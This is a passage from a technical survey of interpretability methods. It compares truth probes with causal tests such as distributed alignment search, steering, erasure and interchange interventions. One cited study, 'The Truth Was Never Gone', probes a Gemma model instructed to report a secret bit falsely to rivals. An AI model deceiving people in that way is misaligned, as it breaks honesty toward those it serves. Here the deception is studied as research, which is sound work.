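In their main experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained a small network on a task with four objects, $w$, $x$, $y$ and $z$. The correct output is "true" if both pairs $(w,x)$ and $(y,z)$ match or if neither does. The program they tested computes whether $w=x$ and whether $y=z$, then compares the two results. In the network's first layer, DAS found subspaces for these two variables with an IIA of up to 1.00. The best assignment of the variables to groups of individual neurons scored 0.60 in a brute-force search, and the neurons closest to the DAS solution scored 0.73. The gap is large, though these scores are on training data and come from the best of three runs.

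Someone who uses DAS still has to guess $k$. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, remove this step with Boundless DAS, which learns the size of the subspace together with the rotation. It replaces the ones and zeros in $M$ with weights between 0 and 1. For a single variable, the weight of entry $i$ is essentially

$$m_i=\sigma\!\left(\frac{b-i}{\beta}\right),$$

where training adjusts the boundary $b$. As $\beta$ shrinks during training, the weights approach 1 below the boundary and 0 above it.

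Wu and colleagues applied Boundless DAS to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model that had to say whether a price lay between two bounds. A program that checks the price against one bound reached an IIA of 0.90, and one that checks it against both reached 0.86. Two other programs that also solve the task perfectly reached only about 0.7, not far above the 0.6 they get with random rotations. When the researchers changed the required answers from "Yes" and "No" to "True" and "False", the subspaces they had learned worked almost as well. This is good evidence that the subspaces carry the result of the comparison and not just a preference for the word "Yes".

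A high IIA shows that a program correctly describes the model, though other programs may too. A low IIA is harder to interpret, because the search may have missed a variable that the model represents nonlinearly, or researchers may not have thought of the right program.

### Three tests for two truth probes

The most direct test is to swap values along each probe's direction, using the same base and source inputs for both probes, and compare the results pair by pair. Overall scores aren't enough, because two probes with an IIA of 0.8 each might both be right on as few as 60% of the pairs. The most informative sources are statements on which the probes disagree. If probe A tracks the facts and probe B tracks Alice's opinion, as some CCS probes did, the source could be a false statement that Alice believes. Inserting A's value should then push the model towards FALSE and inserting B's towards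 TRUE, provided the model uses both variables in its answer.

With swaps too, a direction that works well for reading a variable can work poorly for intervening on it. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) used probes' weight vectors directly as swap directions on 29 grammatical tasks. In one task, a successful swap makes the model continue "The author near the senators" with "are" instead of "is". The table gives the change in log odds for Pythia-6.9B, the largest model tested, averaged over tasks and layers.

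| Direction | Change in log odds |
|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 |
| Logistic probe | 3.42 |
| Difference of means | 2.91 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.27 |
| Random | 0.01 |

Linear discriminant analysis uses $\Sigma_{\text{within}}^{-1}(\mu^+-\mu^-)$, in theory the best direction for reading, but it had less than a tenth of the effect of the difference of means. The logistic probe had a larger effect than the difference of means, the reverse of what Marks and Tegmark found for truth, so neither method is better for every concept. DAS has an unfair advantage because it trains on the outcome the table measures. After Arora and colleagues adjusted for each method's ability to force arbitrary answers, DAS fell to 2.48, below the logistic probe (3.79) and the difference of means (2.85).

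For truth probes, the remedy is again to read truth along the probe's weights and move the activation along its pattern. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) builds this into DAS by allowing any invertible matrix in place of the rotation. A rotation can fully separate only variables that lie at right angles, so it can't fully separate truth from formality in the earlier toy model, but a general invertible matrix can.

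Another test is to train a DAS direction for truth and measure both probes against it. This approach has precedents. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) describes sentiment directions found by several methods, including logistic regression, the difference of means and DAS, and *Pretty Linear Liars* compares regression probes with a DAS direction. However, cosine with the DAS direction is a weak measure of sameness, because two probes that each have a cosine of 0.7 with it may be identical to each other or perpendicular. Comparing the probes' effects on each pair of inputs with those of a DAS swap is more useful. Training DAS from several random starts also helps. If the resulting directions differ from each other as much as they differ from the probes, the probes' distance from any one of them means little.

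The third test restricts DAS to the plane that the two probe directions span. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be perpendicular unit vectors in this plane. Every direction in it has the form

$$d(\theta)=\cos\theta\,q_1+\sin\theta\,q_2,$$

so the search has a single parameter, and one can simply try every angle in steps of a degree. The experimenter compares the best single direction with a swap of the whole plane. If the best direction does as well as the plane, one dimension suffices for the output being tested.

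Testing one output can't show whether the probes capture the same variable. Suppose the probes read the coordinates $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the model's answer depends on $x_1+x_2$. Swapping along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ changes this sum exactly as much as swapping both coordinates does, even if $x_1$ is truth and $x_2$ is the confidence of the wording. A second output that depends on $x_1-x_2$ can distinguish the two swaps. If the source differs from the base by $(2,0)$, swapping both coordinates changes this output by 2, while swapping along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ doesn't change it. If both coordinates are copies of truth, they always change together, so swapping along this one direction should have the same effect as swapping both coordinates on every output.

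### Steering, erasure and DAS in one study

*The Confidence Manifold* reports steering, erasure and DAS experiments on directions that separate correct from incorrect answers to TruthfulQA questions. It presents the three as complementary causal tests. Steering is meant to show that a direction affects the answers, erasure that the direction is necessary, and DAS how many dimensions carry the effect.

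The earlier steering result, a difference of 9.1 percentage points, was for Qwen2-7B and used the weights of a logistic probe fitted on 200 separate questions as the direction. The researchers repeated the test on five more models, using partial least squares to find the direction. For a two-valued label, the first direction this method finds is the difference of means, apart from any rescaling of the data. The table shows how many percentage points the share of wrong answers fell between the strongest negative and the strongest positive push.

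| Model | Wrong without steering | Learned direction | Random | Perpendicular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 56% | 9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 72% | 9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 65% | 10.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59% | 5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63% | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 57% | 2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

The evidence is strong for the first three models and weaker for the rest. With 617 questions per condition, the difference between two error rates has a standard error of about 2.8 points, treating the conditions as independent samples. Both controls changed Gemma's error rate more than the learned direction did, but with the opposite sign. The study subtracts the perpendicular control's effect from the learned direction's effect and reports a specificity of 7.3 points for Gemma, most of which comes from the control.

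The two controls are also nearly identical, because the perpendicular direction is the random one minus its component along the learned direction, and that component is tiny in a space with thousands of dimensions. Several independent random directions would better show how much an arbitrary push changes the answers. The scoring is also rough. It counts an answer as correct if it shares more words with the correct reference answers than with the incorrect ones, and in a separate check its results often differed from a language model's judgments.

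For the erasure test, the researchers removed one direction with RLACE, which learns the projection that best hides a label from linear classifiers, and then measured whether a probe could still separate correct from incorrect answers. The DAS test used stored activations. It swapped $k$ dimensions between the activation for a correct answer and the one for an incorrect answer, and the swap succeeded if a classifier changed its prediction. The researchers did not run the rest of the language model on the swapped activation, and the paper notes that this version of DAS needs no "GPU model loading". The table gives AUROC for both tests.

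| Model | Probe before erasure | Probe after erasure | DAS, 1 dimension | DAS, best | DAS, 32 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.751 | 0.762 (5 dimensions) | 0.735 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.784 | 0.784 (1) | 0.750 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.943 | 0.944 (3) | 0.935 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.909 | 0.916 (3) | 0.894 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.924 | 0.927 (3) | 0.906 |

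Erasure and DAS therefore both measure what a probe or classifier can do with the activations. The erased direction is necessary for linear detection, but the model might answer just as well without it. DAS here bounded the number of dimensions that help a classifier, which does not establish the study's conclusion that at most five dimensions carry the causal effect. Even for the classifier, there is little evidence that more than one dimension matters, since a single dimension comes within about 0.01 of the best score in every model. Of the three tests, only steering measured the model's answers, and it used one direction per model.

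In a version of DAS that tests the language model, researchers would insert the swapped activation at the end of an answer and then ask the model whether the answer was correct. The search gradient would pass through the model's later layers, and IIA would count changes in the model's reply.

The study also provides a promising pair of probes for this test. On HaluEval, another set of correct and incorrect answers, probes trained on TruthfulQA score below chance, with an AUROC between 0.18 and 0.47. New probes trained on HaluEval reach about 0.99, and their direction has a cosine of only 0.08 with the TruthfulQA direction. The researchers describe this as a correctness signal that points in another direction on the new data. The new probes could equally be detecting a different variable, such as how HaluEval's correct and incorrect answers differ in style. Swapping along each direction on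 both datasets would help decide between these explanations.

### When two probes share part of a subspace

If swapping a subspace of several dimensions controls the model's answers better than swapping any single dimension, two probe directions can both lie in that subspace without capturing exactly the same thing. Suppose the subspace has three dimensions, probe A's direction is $(1,0,0)$ and probe B's is $(0.6,\,0.8,\,0)$. If the source and base activations differ by $(1,1,1)$ in this subspace, a swap along A changes the base activation by $(1,0,0)$ and a swap along B changes it by $(0.84,\,1.12,\,0)$. An output that depends only on the first coordinate responds almost equally to both swaps. An output that depends only on the second coordinate responds only to the swap along B, and an output that depends only on the third responds to neither.

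Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, found a case like this in real models. They used prompts about a character's belief about an object's color. Some prompts stated the belief ("Anna believes the cup is blue"), and in others the model had to infer it from what the character had seen. They trained an eight-dimensional DAS subspace for each type of prompt, then swapped values in each subspace to change the model's answers on the other type. In models without instruction tuning, the swaps kept between 74% and 97% of the effect they had on their own type of prompt. But the two subspaces shared only about three dimensions, and these were only partly aligned (cosines between 0.53 and 0.59).

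So the two kinds of belief partly overlap in these models, and the overlap can be asymmetric. In an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, the subspace for inferred beliefs kept 89% of its effect when applied to stated beliefs, while the subspace for stated beliefs kept only 47% when applied to inferred ones. Researchers comparing two truth probes should therefore test transfer in both directions.

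In a contrasting case from the same study, a prompt says that Anna believes the cup is blue but that it is really red. One subspace at the end of the question makes the model answer with the believed color, and another makes it answer with the real one. Each worked in every test on its own kind of question but recovered at most 28% of the effect on the other kind. Steele and colleagues had set 30% as the limit for calling two subspaces separate before they tested two further families of models, so they could not choose it to suit those results.

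You can't infer the number of variables in a subspace from its number of dimensions. One variable can occupy several dimensions, as it would if the model stored several copies of truth, and a subspace that behaves like one variable can contain several. In BERT, for example, Geiger and colleagues found that a subspace that seemed to represent whether one word entails another (as "taxi" entails "car") split almost perfectly into two parts, each representing the identity of one word.

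A subspace that seems to carry truth could similarly hold the identities of the city and the country. Swapping the whole subspace would then change the model's label just as swapping a truth variable should. To check, an experimenter can search the subspace for a part that carries only the city. With "The city of Paris is in France." as the source and "The city of Chicago is in Canada." as the base, swapping that part should leave the label at FALSE, because Paris isn't in Canada either. Swapping a real truth variable should change it to TRUE. If two truth probes read different parts of such a subspace, swapping both parts at once could look like swapping truth even though neither probe captures truth.

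## Directions that carry information the model does not use

A probe can read a variable accurately along a direction that has no influence on the output. Finding out how this happens requires a variable whose correct effect on the output is known in advance. Truth has no such fixed effect, as Herrmann and Levinstein concede, so *Pretty Linear Liars* fits several probes to each of two other variables.

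### Two variables with a known effect

One test uses a small transformer trained to predict sequences made from three symbols, which a hidden Markov model with three hidden states generates. An ideal predictor tracks the probability of each hidden state, and these three probabilities determine the correct probability of each possible next symbol. The researchers can therefore calculate what the network should output if an intervention changes them. They trained probes for the three probabilities on every sequence of one to eight symbols.

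The other test uses Llama-2-7B and people's birth years. The prompt is a name followed by "was born in 19", so the next token gives the decade. Weighting the digits 0 to 9 by their probabilities gives an expected decade. The probes read the birth year from the layer 8 activation at the last token of the name. To test a direction, the researchers replaced one person's value along it (the base) with another person's (the source). If the base was born in the 1920s and the source in the 1980s, the expected decade should move from about 2 to about 8. Earlier work had found directions that control birth years in this kind of model, so a failed swap points to a problem with the probe.

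Each test compared three directions. The first comes from ordinary least squares (OLS), which minimises the squared error of the readings. The second comes from ridge regression, which minimises that error plus a penalty, $\lambda$ times the squared length of the weight vector. The third comes from DAS, which selects a direction without using the accuracy of its readings.

### Why the weights pile up on directions that barely vary

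The weights have a simple formula if one describes the activations by their principal components, which are perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated. Let $z_j$ be the value of activation $j$ along one component and $f_j$ the target, both shifted to average zero over $n$ examples. Because the components are uncorrelated, the problem splits into a separate one for each component. The weight $w$ minimises

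$$\sum_j (w z_j-f_j)^2+\lambda w^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $w\big(\sum_j z_j^2+\lambda\big)=\sum_j z_jf_j$, and dividing by $n$ gives

$$w=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(z,f)}{\sigma_z^2+\lambda/n}.$$

For OLS, $\lambda=0$ and the weight is the covariance divided by the variance. A component that is uncorrelated with the target still has a chance covariance of about $\sigma_z\sigma_f/\sqrt n$ in a sample of size $n$. Its OLS weight is about $\sigma_f/(\sigma_z\sqrt n)$, which grows without limit as $\sigma_z$ shrinks.

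With 8,000 examples and a target with standard deviation 1, a useful component with standard deviation 2 and covariance 1 with the target gets a weight of $1/4=0.25$. A useless component with standard deviation 0.001 has a chance covariance of about 0.000011 and gets a weight of about $0.000011/0.000001=11$. The probe's direction therefore points almost entirely along the useless component, but its readings barely change, because a weight of 11 on a value of 0.001 contributes only 0.011. With $\lambda=10{,}000$, the penalty adds $10{,}000/8{,}000=1.25$ to both denominators, which reduces the useful component's weight to 0.19 and the useless one's to 0.000009.

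As $\lambda$ keeps growing, the weights become proportional to the covariances between the features and the label. For a true/false label, these covariances are proportional to the difference between the class means, so ridge regression on truth labels would move from $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+-\mu^-)$ towards the difference-of-means direction. The penalty alone could therefore produce part of the gap that steering experiments found between logistic and difference-of-means probes.

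### An accurate probe with no effect

The table shows the results for the value of $\lambda$ that gave the best interventions. The intervention loss is the mean squared difference between the output after an intervention and the correct output. In the sequence network, each method yields a plane, and the angle is the larger of the two angles between planes.

| Test | Method | Reading error | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
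|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | OLS | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| | Ridge ($\lambda=0.1$) | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Birth years | OLS | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| | Ridge ($\lambda=10^4$) | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

On birth years, swapping along the OLS direction gives a loss of 13.7, the same as making no swap. Swapping along the ridge regression or DAS direction roughly halves the loss, so even these directions control the decade only partly. The target has a variance of 1, so readings along the OLS direction account for 93% of the variation in birth years. The DAS direction is the best of the three for setting the birth year but the worst for reading it, accounting for only 31% of the variation.

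The OLS weights are concentrated where the formula predicts. In the sequence network, one component with a variance of about $10^{-18}$ holds 91.5% of the squared weight. Components that have no effect alone might still have one in combination, so the researchers also used DAS to search the span of the components with the largest OLS weights, 7 in the sequence network and 100 in Llama. The search found no direction that affected the output. However, the 100 Llama components hold only about a third of that probe's squared weight, so the Llama search was far from complete.

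The ridge probe gives little weight to the largest principal component in Llama, which has about 6,700 times the variance of the ridge direction. Ridge regression therefore did not simply pick the direction that varies most.

In these experiments, the OLS birth-year direction is "inert" only in the sense that ordinary variation along it does not change the output. A swap along it typically moves the activation only about a fourteenth as far as a swap along the ridge direction. A much larger push could still change the output, but it would produce values that the model never computes on real inputs.

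For birth years, testing the probes on new data would have exposed the problem. When the researchers held out a fifth of the prompts, the OLS error rose from 0.05 on the training prompts to 0.38 on the held-out ones, while the ridge error rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. Llama's activations have 4,096 components, and for 3,976 of them the covariance with birth year was within three standard errors of zero. Chance covariances don't recur in new prompts, so the weights fitted to them add error.

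Testing on new data can detect a covariance that arose by chance, but not a stable one that the network ignores, which is the problem in the sequence network. On held-out sequences, the OLS probe was still about ten times more accurate than the ridge probe, with an error of 0.0004 against 0.0049, but its directions were still inert. The small covariances recur from one sequence to another even though the network does not use them. *Pretty Linear Liars* does not establish their origin.

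Both targets are continuous, only one of the networks is a language model, and neither probe concerns truth. The formula applies to regression, whereas most truth probes are logistic. *Decodability is Not Causality* found that logistic truth probes in Gemma-2-9B are also sensitive to the penalty. Across four penalty settings, the probe's training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but the 30 sparse-autoencoder features with the largest weights changed. The three probes with a penalty shared about 23, 18 and 4 of these features with the probe without one, in order of increasing penalty. The paper did not steer along these probes, so it is unknown how much their effects differ. Anyone who compares two logistic truth probes should at least check that they have the same penalty.

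### When the model may not use the variable at all

Regularisation can't explain every failure, because difference-of-means probes fail too. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of Norlandia. The model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things. From layer 5 onwards, a logistic probe and the difference of means still both separated invented from real perfectly. Adding the difference of means to the activations should have increased refusals, but it reduced them.

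The output does respond to this direction. A likely explanation is that the two groups of questions differ in more than whether the model knows the answer. Galeone and colleagues suspect differences in the structure of the prompts. Even the length of the name's input vector, before any layer has processed it, distinguishes invented names from real ones with 83% accuracy. A direction that mixes several such differences can separate the two groups perfectly and still shift the answer the wrong way.

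They also built directions from the model's output weights, which contain one vector for each token. Moving the final activation along a token's vector makes that token more likely to come next. Their refusal direction is the average vector for openings such as "No" and "cannot" minus the average for openings such as "Yes". A second direction contrasts cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" with confident ones such as "Paris", and they used it as a hand-picked detector. Pushing along it reduced made-up answers from about 70% to about 40%.

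The cosine between the hand-picked detector and the refusal direction was 0.12, and it stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 across four models. Galeone and colleagues treat this as a stable signature of the gap between detecting and acting. The word lists are a simpler explanation, because "I" and "The" have the same role in both directions, while "It" has opposite roles. If the vectors of different tokens were perpendicular and equally long, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11.

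A small angle isn't necessary for control. In a second experiment, Galeone and colleagues found a direction that removed unwanted formatting marks from all of Gemma's JSON output. Projecting activations onto it also showed whether the marks would appear. A direction fitted to activations with and without the marks was nearly perpendicular to it. They conclude that the angle between two separately built directions does not predict whether a behavior can be steered.

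A probe may also detect a property of the question rather than the model's state. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B answer 784 factual questions and graded each answer as correct, wrong or a refusal. One probe at layer 18 predicted which answers would be correct. Pushing along its direction corrected 17% of 30 wrong answers, and so did pushing equally hard in the opposite direction. The changes were concentrated on a few questions where the model was already close to the right answer.

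Kazei's explanation is that a correct answer requires a specific fact, which no single direction can supply. The probe's accuracy also gives little reason to expect an effect. It was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best classifier that used features of the question's wording, subject and expected difficulty instead of the activations. A direction that mostly tracks how hard a question looks would show this pattern.

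### Equal accuracy, unequal control

Refusals were easier to control because one opening phrase suits almost any question. Kazei trained two probes to predict whether Qwen would refuse or give a wrong answer. One used the last layer's activations after the final normalisation step, which rescales them, and the other used them before it. Their accuracies were 89.4% and 88.9%, but the cosine between their directions was only 0.49.

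Kazei then shifted the pre-normalisation activations along each direction by 0.9 times the activation's length. On held-out questions that Qwen had answered wrongly, the direction from the normalised activations changed the first word to a typical refusal opening 92% of the time. The direction from the pre-normalisation activations did so only 41% of the time, even though its probe was trained at the exact point of the intervention. Two probes for the same label can therefore be equally accurate while one direction has more than twice the effect of the other.

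The size of such a difference depends on the dose. Kazei compared three directions: the stronger probe's, that of a single sparse-autoencoder feature, and one optimised to promote refusal openings. The angles between them range from 50° to 81°.

| Push, relative to activation length | Probe | Single feature | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 22% | 40% | 54% |
| 0.30 | 35% | 91% | 100% |
| 0.91 | 92% | 100% | 100% |

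An experimenter who tried only the largest push would conclude that all three directions work about equally well. In the full replies, each direction turned roughly 30% of the wrong answers into refusals, and forcing the reply to begin with "As" did so for 37%. The three directions seem to act through the opening word, which is the only thing they clearly share.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* reports a comparable gap between two truth probes. Each prompt contains a secret bit, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Both probes are logistic and trained to predict the true bit, but one is trained only on ally prompts and the other on both ally and rival prompts. At the final layer of a Gemma-2-9B model instructed to deceive rivals, the probe trained on both kinds predicted the bit perfectly on rival prompts. The ally-only probe ranked those prompts almost exactly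 backwards, with an AUROC of 0.015.

Steering reversed the order of the two directions. The researchers steered the model along each direction at layer 32 and measured the share of truthful answers to rivals when the bit was 1. Across the steering strengths tested, this share ranged from 16% to 93% with the ally-only direction, but only from 37% to 52% with the direction from the probe trained on both allies and rivals.

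There may really be two variables here. With an ally, the true bit and the intended answer are always the same, so the ally-only probe may have learned to read the intended answer. A direction that carries the intended answer would have more effect on the model's output. But the steering experiment doesn't settle this, because the researchers applied the same steering to every prompt, and a general bias towards one answer could produce the same results.

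The effects also depended on the layer. At layers 8 and 16, the two directions were almost identical and had similar effects. The gap between their effects appeared at layers 24 and 32. At layer 40 of 42, neither direction had much effect, although the cosine between them was lowest there, at 0.54. An experimenter who tested only layer 40 could have wrongly concluded that the model uses neither direction.

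### Moving a value too little or too far

The same direction can look essential in one test and irrelevant in another, depending on the scale of the intervention. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) used questions about cause and effect in which the prompt contradicts common sense, for instance by describing a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. In eight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, a logistic probe recovered the answer that follows from the prompt at least 97% of the time, but the models' own yes-or-no answers were right 35% to 53% of the time.

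Ding and Zhang then intervened on a direction at layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B, near the output. They had derived it from pairs of prompts that ask whether one thing causes another and whether the reverse is true. Three tests gave very different results:

- Removing the direction reduced the difference between the model's outputs on paired prompts by 96%. Removing a random direction left it almost unchanged.
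- Setting the value along the direction to other levels, up to two standard deviations higher, changed the accuracy of the answers by at most 2.5 percentage points.
- Replacing the whole activation with one from a matched common-sense question corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers.

The values along the direction help explain the contrast between the first two tests. They average 26.3 on common-sense questions and 24.1 on the others, with a standard deviation of 3.8. Moving a question from one average to the other therefore changes its value by only about half a standard deviation. Removal sets the value to zero, a change about eleven times as large. A change that large could make the outputs for paired prompts alike by pushing both towards the same answer, whether or not the model normally compares them along this direction. The random direction doesn't control for this, because activations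 have only a small component along it. Setting both values in each pair to their midpoint would be a fairer test.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of the second intervention's effect. Ding and Zhang moved all the questions to the same value, and the correct answer is "Yes" for about half of them. If the intervention made "Yes" more likely for every question, it would correct some answers and spoil others. Accuracy could then stay the same despite a real effect, which the log odds of "Yes" over "No" would show.

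There are other explanations for the weak effect. A probe trained on one wording of the questions averaged only 67% accuracy on other wordings, so its output depends partly on the phrasing. The model also uses the information when the question has a different format. When choosing between two arrows labelled A and B, Qwen2.5-7B picked the right causal direction 99% of the time, compared with 26% for a plain question about whether one thing caused the other. A direction with no effect on a yes-or-no answer might well affect this choice.

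Pushes can also be too large to interpret. Kazei's strongest pushes on Llama-3.2-3B were about eight times as long as the activation. Among 12 questions the model had answered wrongly, a push towards refusal raised the refusal rate from 0% to 75%, and a push away from refusal raised it to 83%. The sign of the push hardly matters at that size, so such pushes can't be used to compare two probes.

### Two probes that read one variable when only one can set it

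Two truth probes can have unequal causal effects even when they capture the same variable. Suppose the earlier toy model, which carries truth in two coordinates but uses only the first, has a second coordinate that varies a thousand times less, so that $x=(t,\,0.001t)$ with $t=\pm1$. Probe A reads the first coordinate and probe B reads the second multiplied by 1,000, so their readings are identical. Swapping A's value between a false statement and a true one moves the activation by 2 and changes the answer, while swapping B's value moves it by 0.002 and does not change the answer. The probes fail the causal criterion even though the data contain only one variable, because the model does not use the coordinate that B reads.

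A probe's pattern is the direction in which activations vary together with its reading. Moving activations along the patterns solves the problem here, because both patterns are $(1,\,0.001)$ and setting either reading to a given value therefore has the same effect. For an OLS probe, the pattern is the covariance of the activations with the target, and ridge regression approaches the same direction as the penalty grows. An inert OLS probe for birth years might therefore become effective if the experimenter kept its weights for reading but moved the activation along its pattern. It would probably not match the best ridge probe, since the ridge probe's angle to the DAS direction increased again at the largest penalties.

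Converting a probe's direction to a pattern does not help with a difference-of-means direction, which is already a pattern. In such cases, how the effects vary across inputs and outputs is more informative than their overall size. If B's effects are a constant fraction of A's across many inputs and outputs, the simplest explanation is that both directions move a single variable and B's moves it less. If B's effects are larger than A's on some outputs and have the opposite sign on others, B's direction changes something that A's does not. That could be a second truth-like variable or an unrelated feature such as the structure of the prompt.

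It also helps here to push along A and read with B at a later layer, as suggested for steering. If B's reading changes about as much as it would if the statement changed, B probably reads the variable that A sets, or something the model computes from it. The game with allies and rivals shows how to separate these two possibilities. Changing the true bit from 0 to 1 should raise the reading of a truth probe in every prompt. It should raise the reading of a probe for the intended answer when the model is talking to an ally, and lower it when the model is talking to a rival.

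## Effects that come from the intervention and not from the model

Swapping values along an inert direction has no effect, even though the direction carries information about truth. But swapping values along a direction that the model does not ordinarily use can change the answer exactly as predicted. This is a serious problem for comparing two probes, because under the causal criterion, matching effects are evidence that the probes capture the same variable.

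### Waking a dormant direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain the problem with a network that has three hidden values. Let the input $x$ be $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one. The network computes

$$h=x\,(1,\,0,\,1),\qquad y=2h_2+h_3,$$

so its output is simply $x$. The first coordinate varies with truth, but it is disconnected, because the output ignores it. The second is dormant: it could change the output, but it is zero on every input. Only the third carries truth from the input to the output.

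Suppose the base is a false statement, with $h=(-1,0,-1)$, and the source is a true one, with $h=(1,0,1)$. Swapping the third coordinate gives $(-1,0,1)$ and an output of 1. Swapping only the first or only the second leaves the output at $-1$. But swapping along $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which combines the first two directions, adds $(1,1,0)$ to the base. This gives $(0,1,-1)$ and an output of $2-1=1$. The output changes because the two statements differ in the disconnected first coordinate, and a swap along $v$ uses that difference to change the dormant second coordinate, which does affect the output.

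A probe that reads along $v$ and a probe that reads the third coordinate both classify every statement correctly. Their directions are perpendicular, and swaps along either one have the same effect on this output. On real inputs only the third coordinate affects the answer, but an experimenter would conclude from the swaps that the model uses both directions.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that mention Mary and John, then say that John gave something to someone, stopping just before the recipient's name. The correct next word is "Mary". They used DAS to find a direction for whether the repeated name, here John, was mentioned first or second. They searched once in the residual stream after layer 8 and once in the hidden activations of that layer's MLP, the block that processes each token position separately. Earlier work had found that this MLP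 contributes little to the task. It maps 3,072 hidden values to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activation are disconnected.

The table shows how much each swap reduced the log odds of the correct name. A reduction of 100% means that the correct name lost its whole advantage on average.

| What the swap replaces | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |
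| The learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that later layers cannot read, and replacing the whole activation slightly strengthens the correct answer. In the residual stream, removing the disconnected part makes little difference. (No part of the residual stream is disconnected from everything, so here they removed what three attention heads that copy the name do not read.)

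Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding such a direction is little evidence of what the MLP has learned. They recommend running searches like DAS in the residual stream, where most truth probes are already applied.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objecting mainly that removing the disconnected part also disqualifies good directions. In the three-coordinate network, moving the activation by $(0,-1,2)$ leaves the output unchanged, so even the third coordinate has a disconnected part. Removing that part leaves $(0,\,0.4,\,0.2)$, and a swap along this shortened vector has only 20% of the original effect.

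This figure depends on leaving the vector short. Stretching it to unit length recovers the full effect, although Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the problem worse. The objection still holds in another form, because the test doesn't favor the third coordinate at either length. The same calculation for $v$ gives 40% with the short vector and 100% with the stretched one. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in this network, because rotating the coordinates gives $v$ the third coordinate's role.

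Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. The MLP direction flipped only 4% of predictions on a task the model gets right 92% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues prefer log odds because several components usually contribute to an answer, so a component that shifts the log odds by half matters even if it flips few answers alone. For the same reason, log odds are the better measure for comparing probes.

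Both sides accept the mathematics but disagree about what it means. Wu and colleagues would regard well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure". Makelov and colleagues find this implausible because, by their argument, such a direction should exist in almost every MLP between two communicating components, and it would be odd if all of these MLPs contained pathways that happen to cancel. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, suggest that the answer depends on the purpose of the explanation. A direction that lets people predict and control a model can be useful even if it misdescribes the model's ordinary computation. But the question about two truth probes concerns the variable the model itself uses, so the worry is justified here whatever one calls the effect.

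The same mechanism can also make one pathway look like two. Two searches may find directions that share a dormant part but have perpendicular disconnected parts. If each direction weights its two parts equally, the cosine between the directions is only 0.5, although both affect the output through the same dormant part. Replacing the whole activation at the same place guards against both mistakes, because it shows what the model does with the difference between the two inputs.

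### Whole-state patching as a reference

Tanyel and Ayvaz use whole-state patching as the standard of comparison for every learned direction. Whole-state patching involves no training, so it transfers only what the model computed on the source input. At the last activation before the output, its effect equals the total effect $T$ of replacing the whole input. At most other single positions, the effect has to be measured.

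A learned direction often has a larger effect than the whole activation that contains it. Because the effects of perpendicular parts add up to first order, this happens exactly when the other parts together push the output back. With $g$ the gradient of the output contrast at the midpoint of each pair and $\Delta$ the difference between source and base activations, the average effect of a swap along a unit direction $d$ is

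$$d^\top M d,\qquad M=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[g\Delta^\top+\Delta g^\top\big].$$

The effect therefore lies between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of $M$, while the effect of the whole is the sum of all the eigenvalues. The model and the inputs set this range, and the training objective determines where in it a learned direction's effect falls.

If all pairs share one gradient direction, at an angle $\theta$ to the average change in activation, then

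$$\frac{\text{largest effect of one direction}}{\text{effect of the whole}}=\frac12\left(1+\frac1{\cos\theta}\right).$$

In the three-coordinate network the angle is about 72°, so intervening along some direction has twice the effect of actually changing the statement's truth value. As the angle approaches 90°, the effect of changing the whole activation approaches zero, but the largest effect from intervening along a single direction does not. This limiting case has the same form as the illusion that Makelov and colleagues describe if the inputs also never move the activation along the gradient.

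### Changing only the training objective

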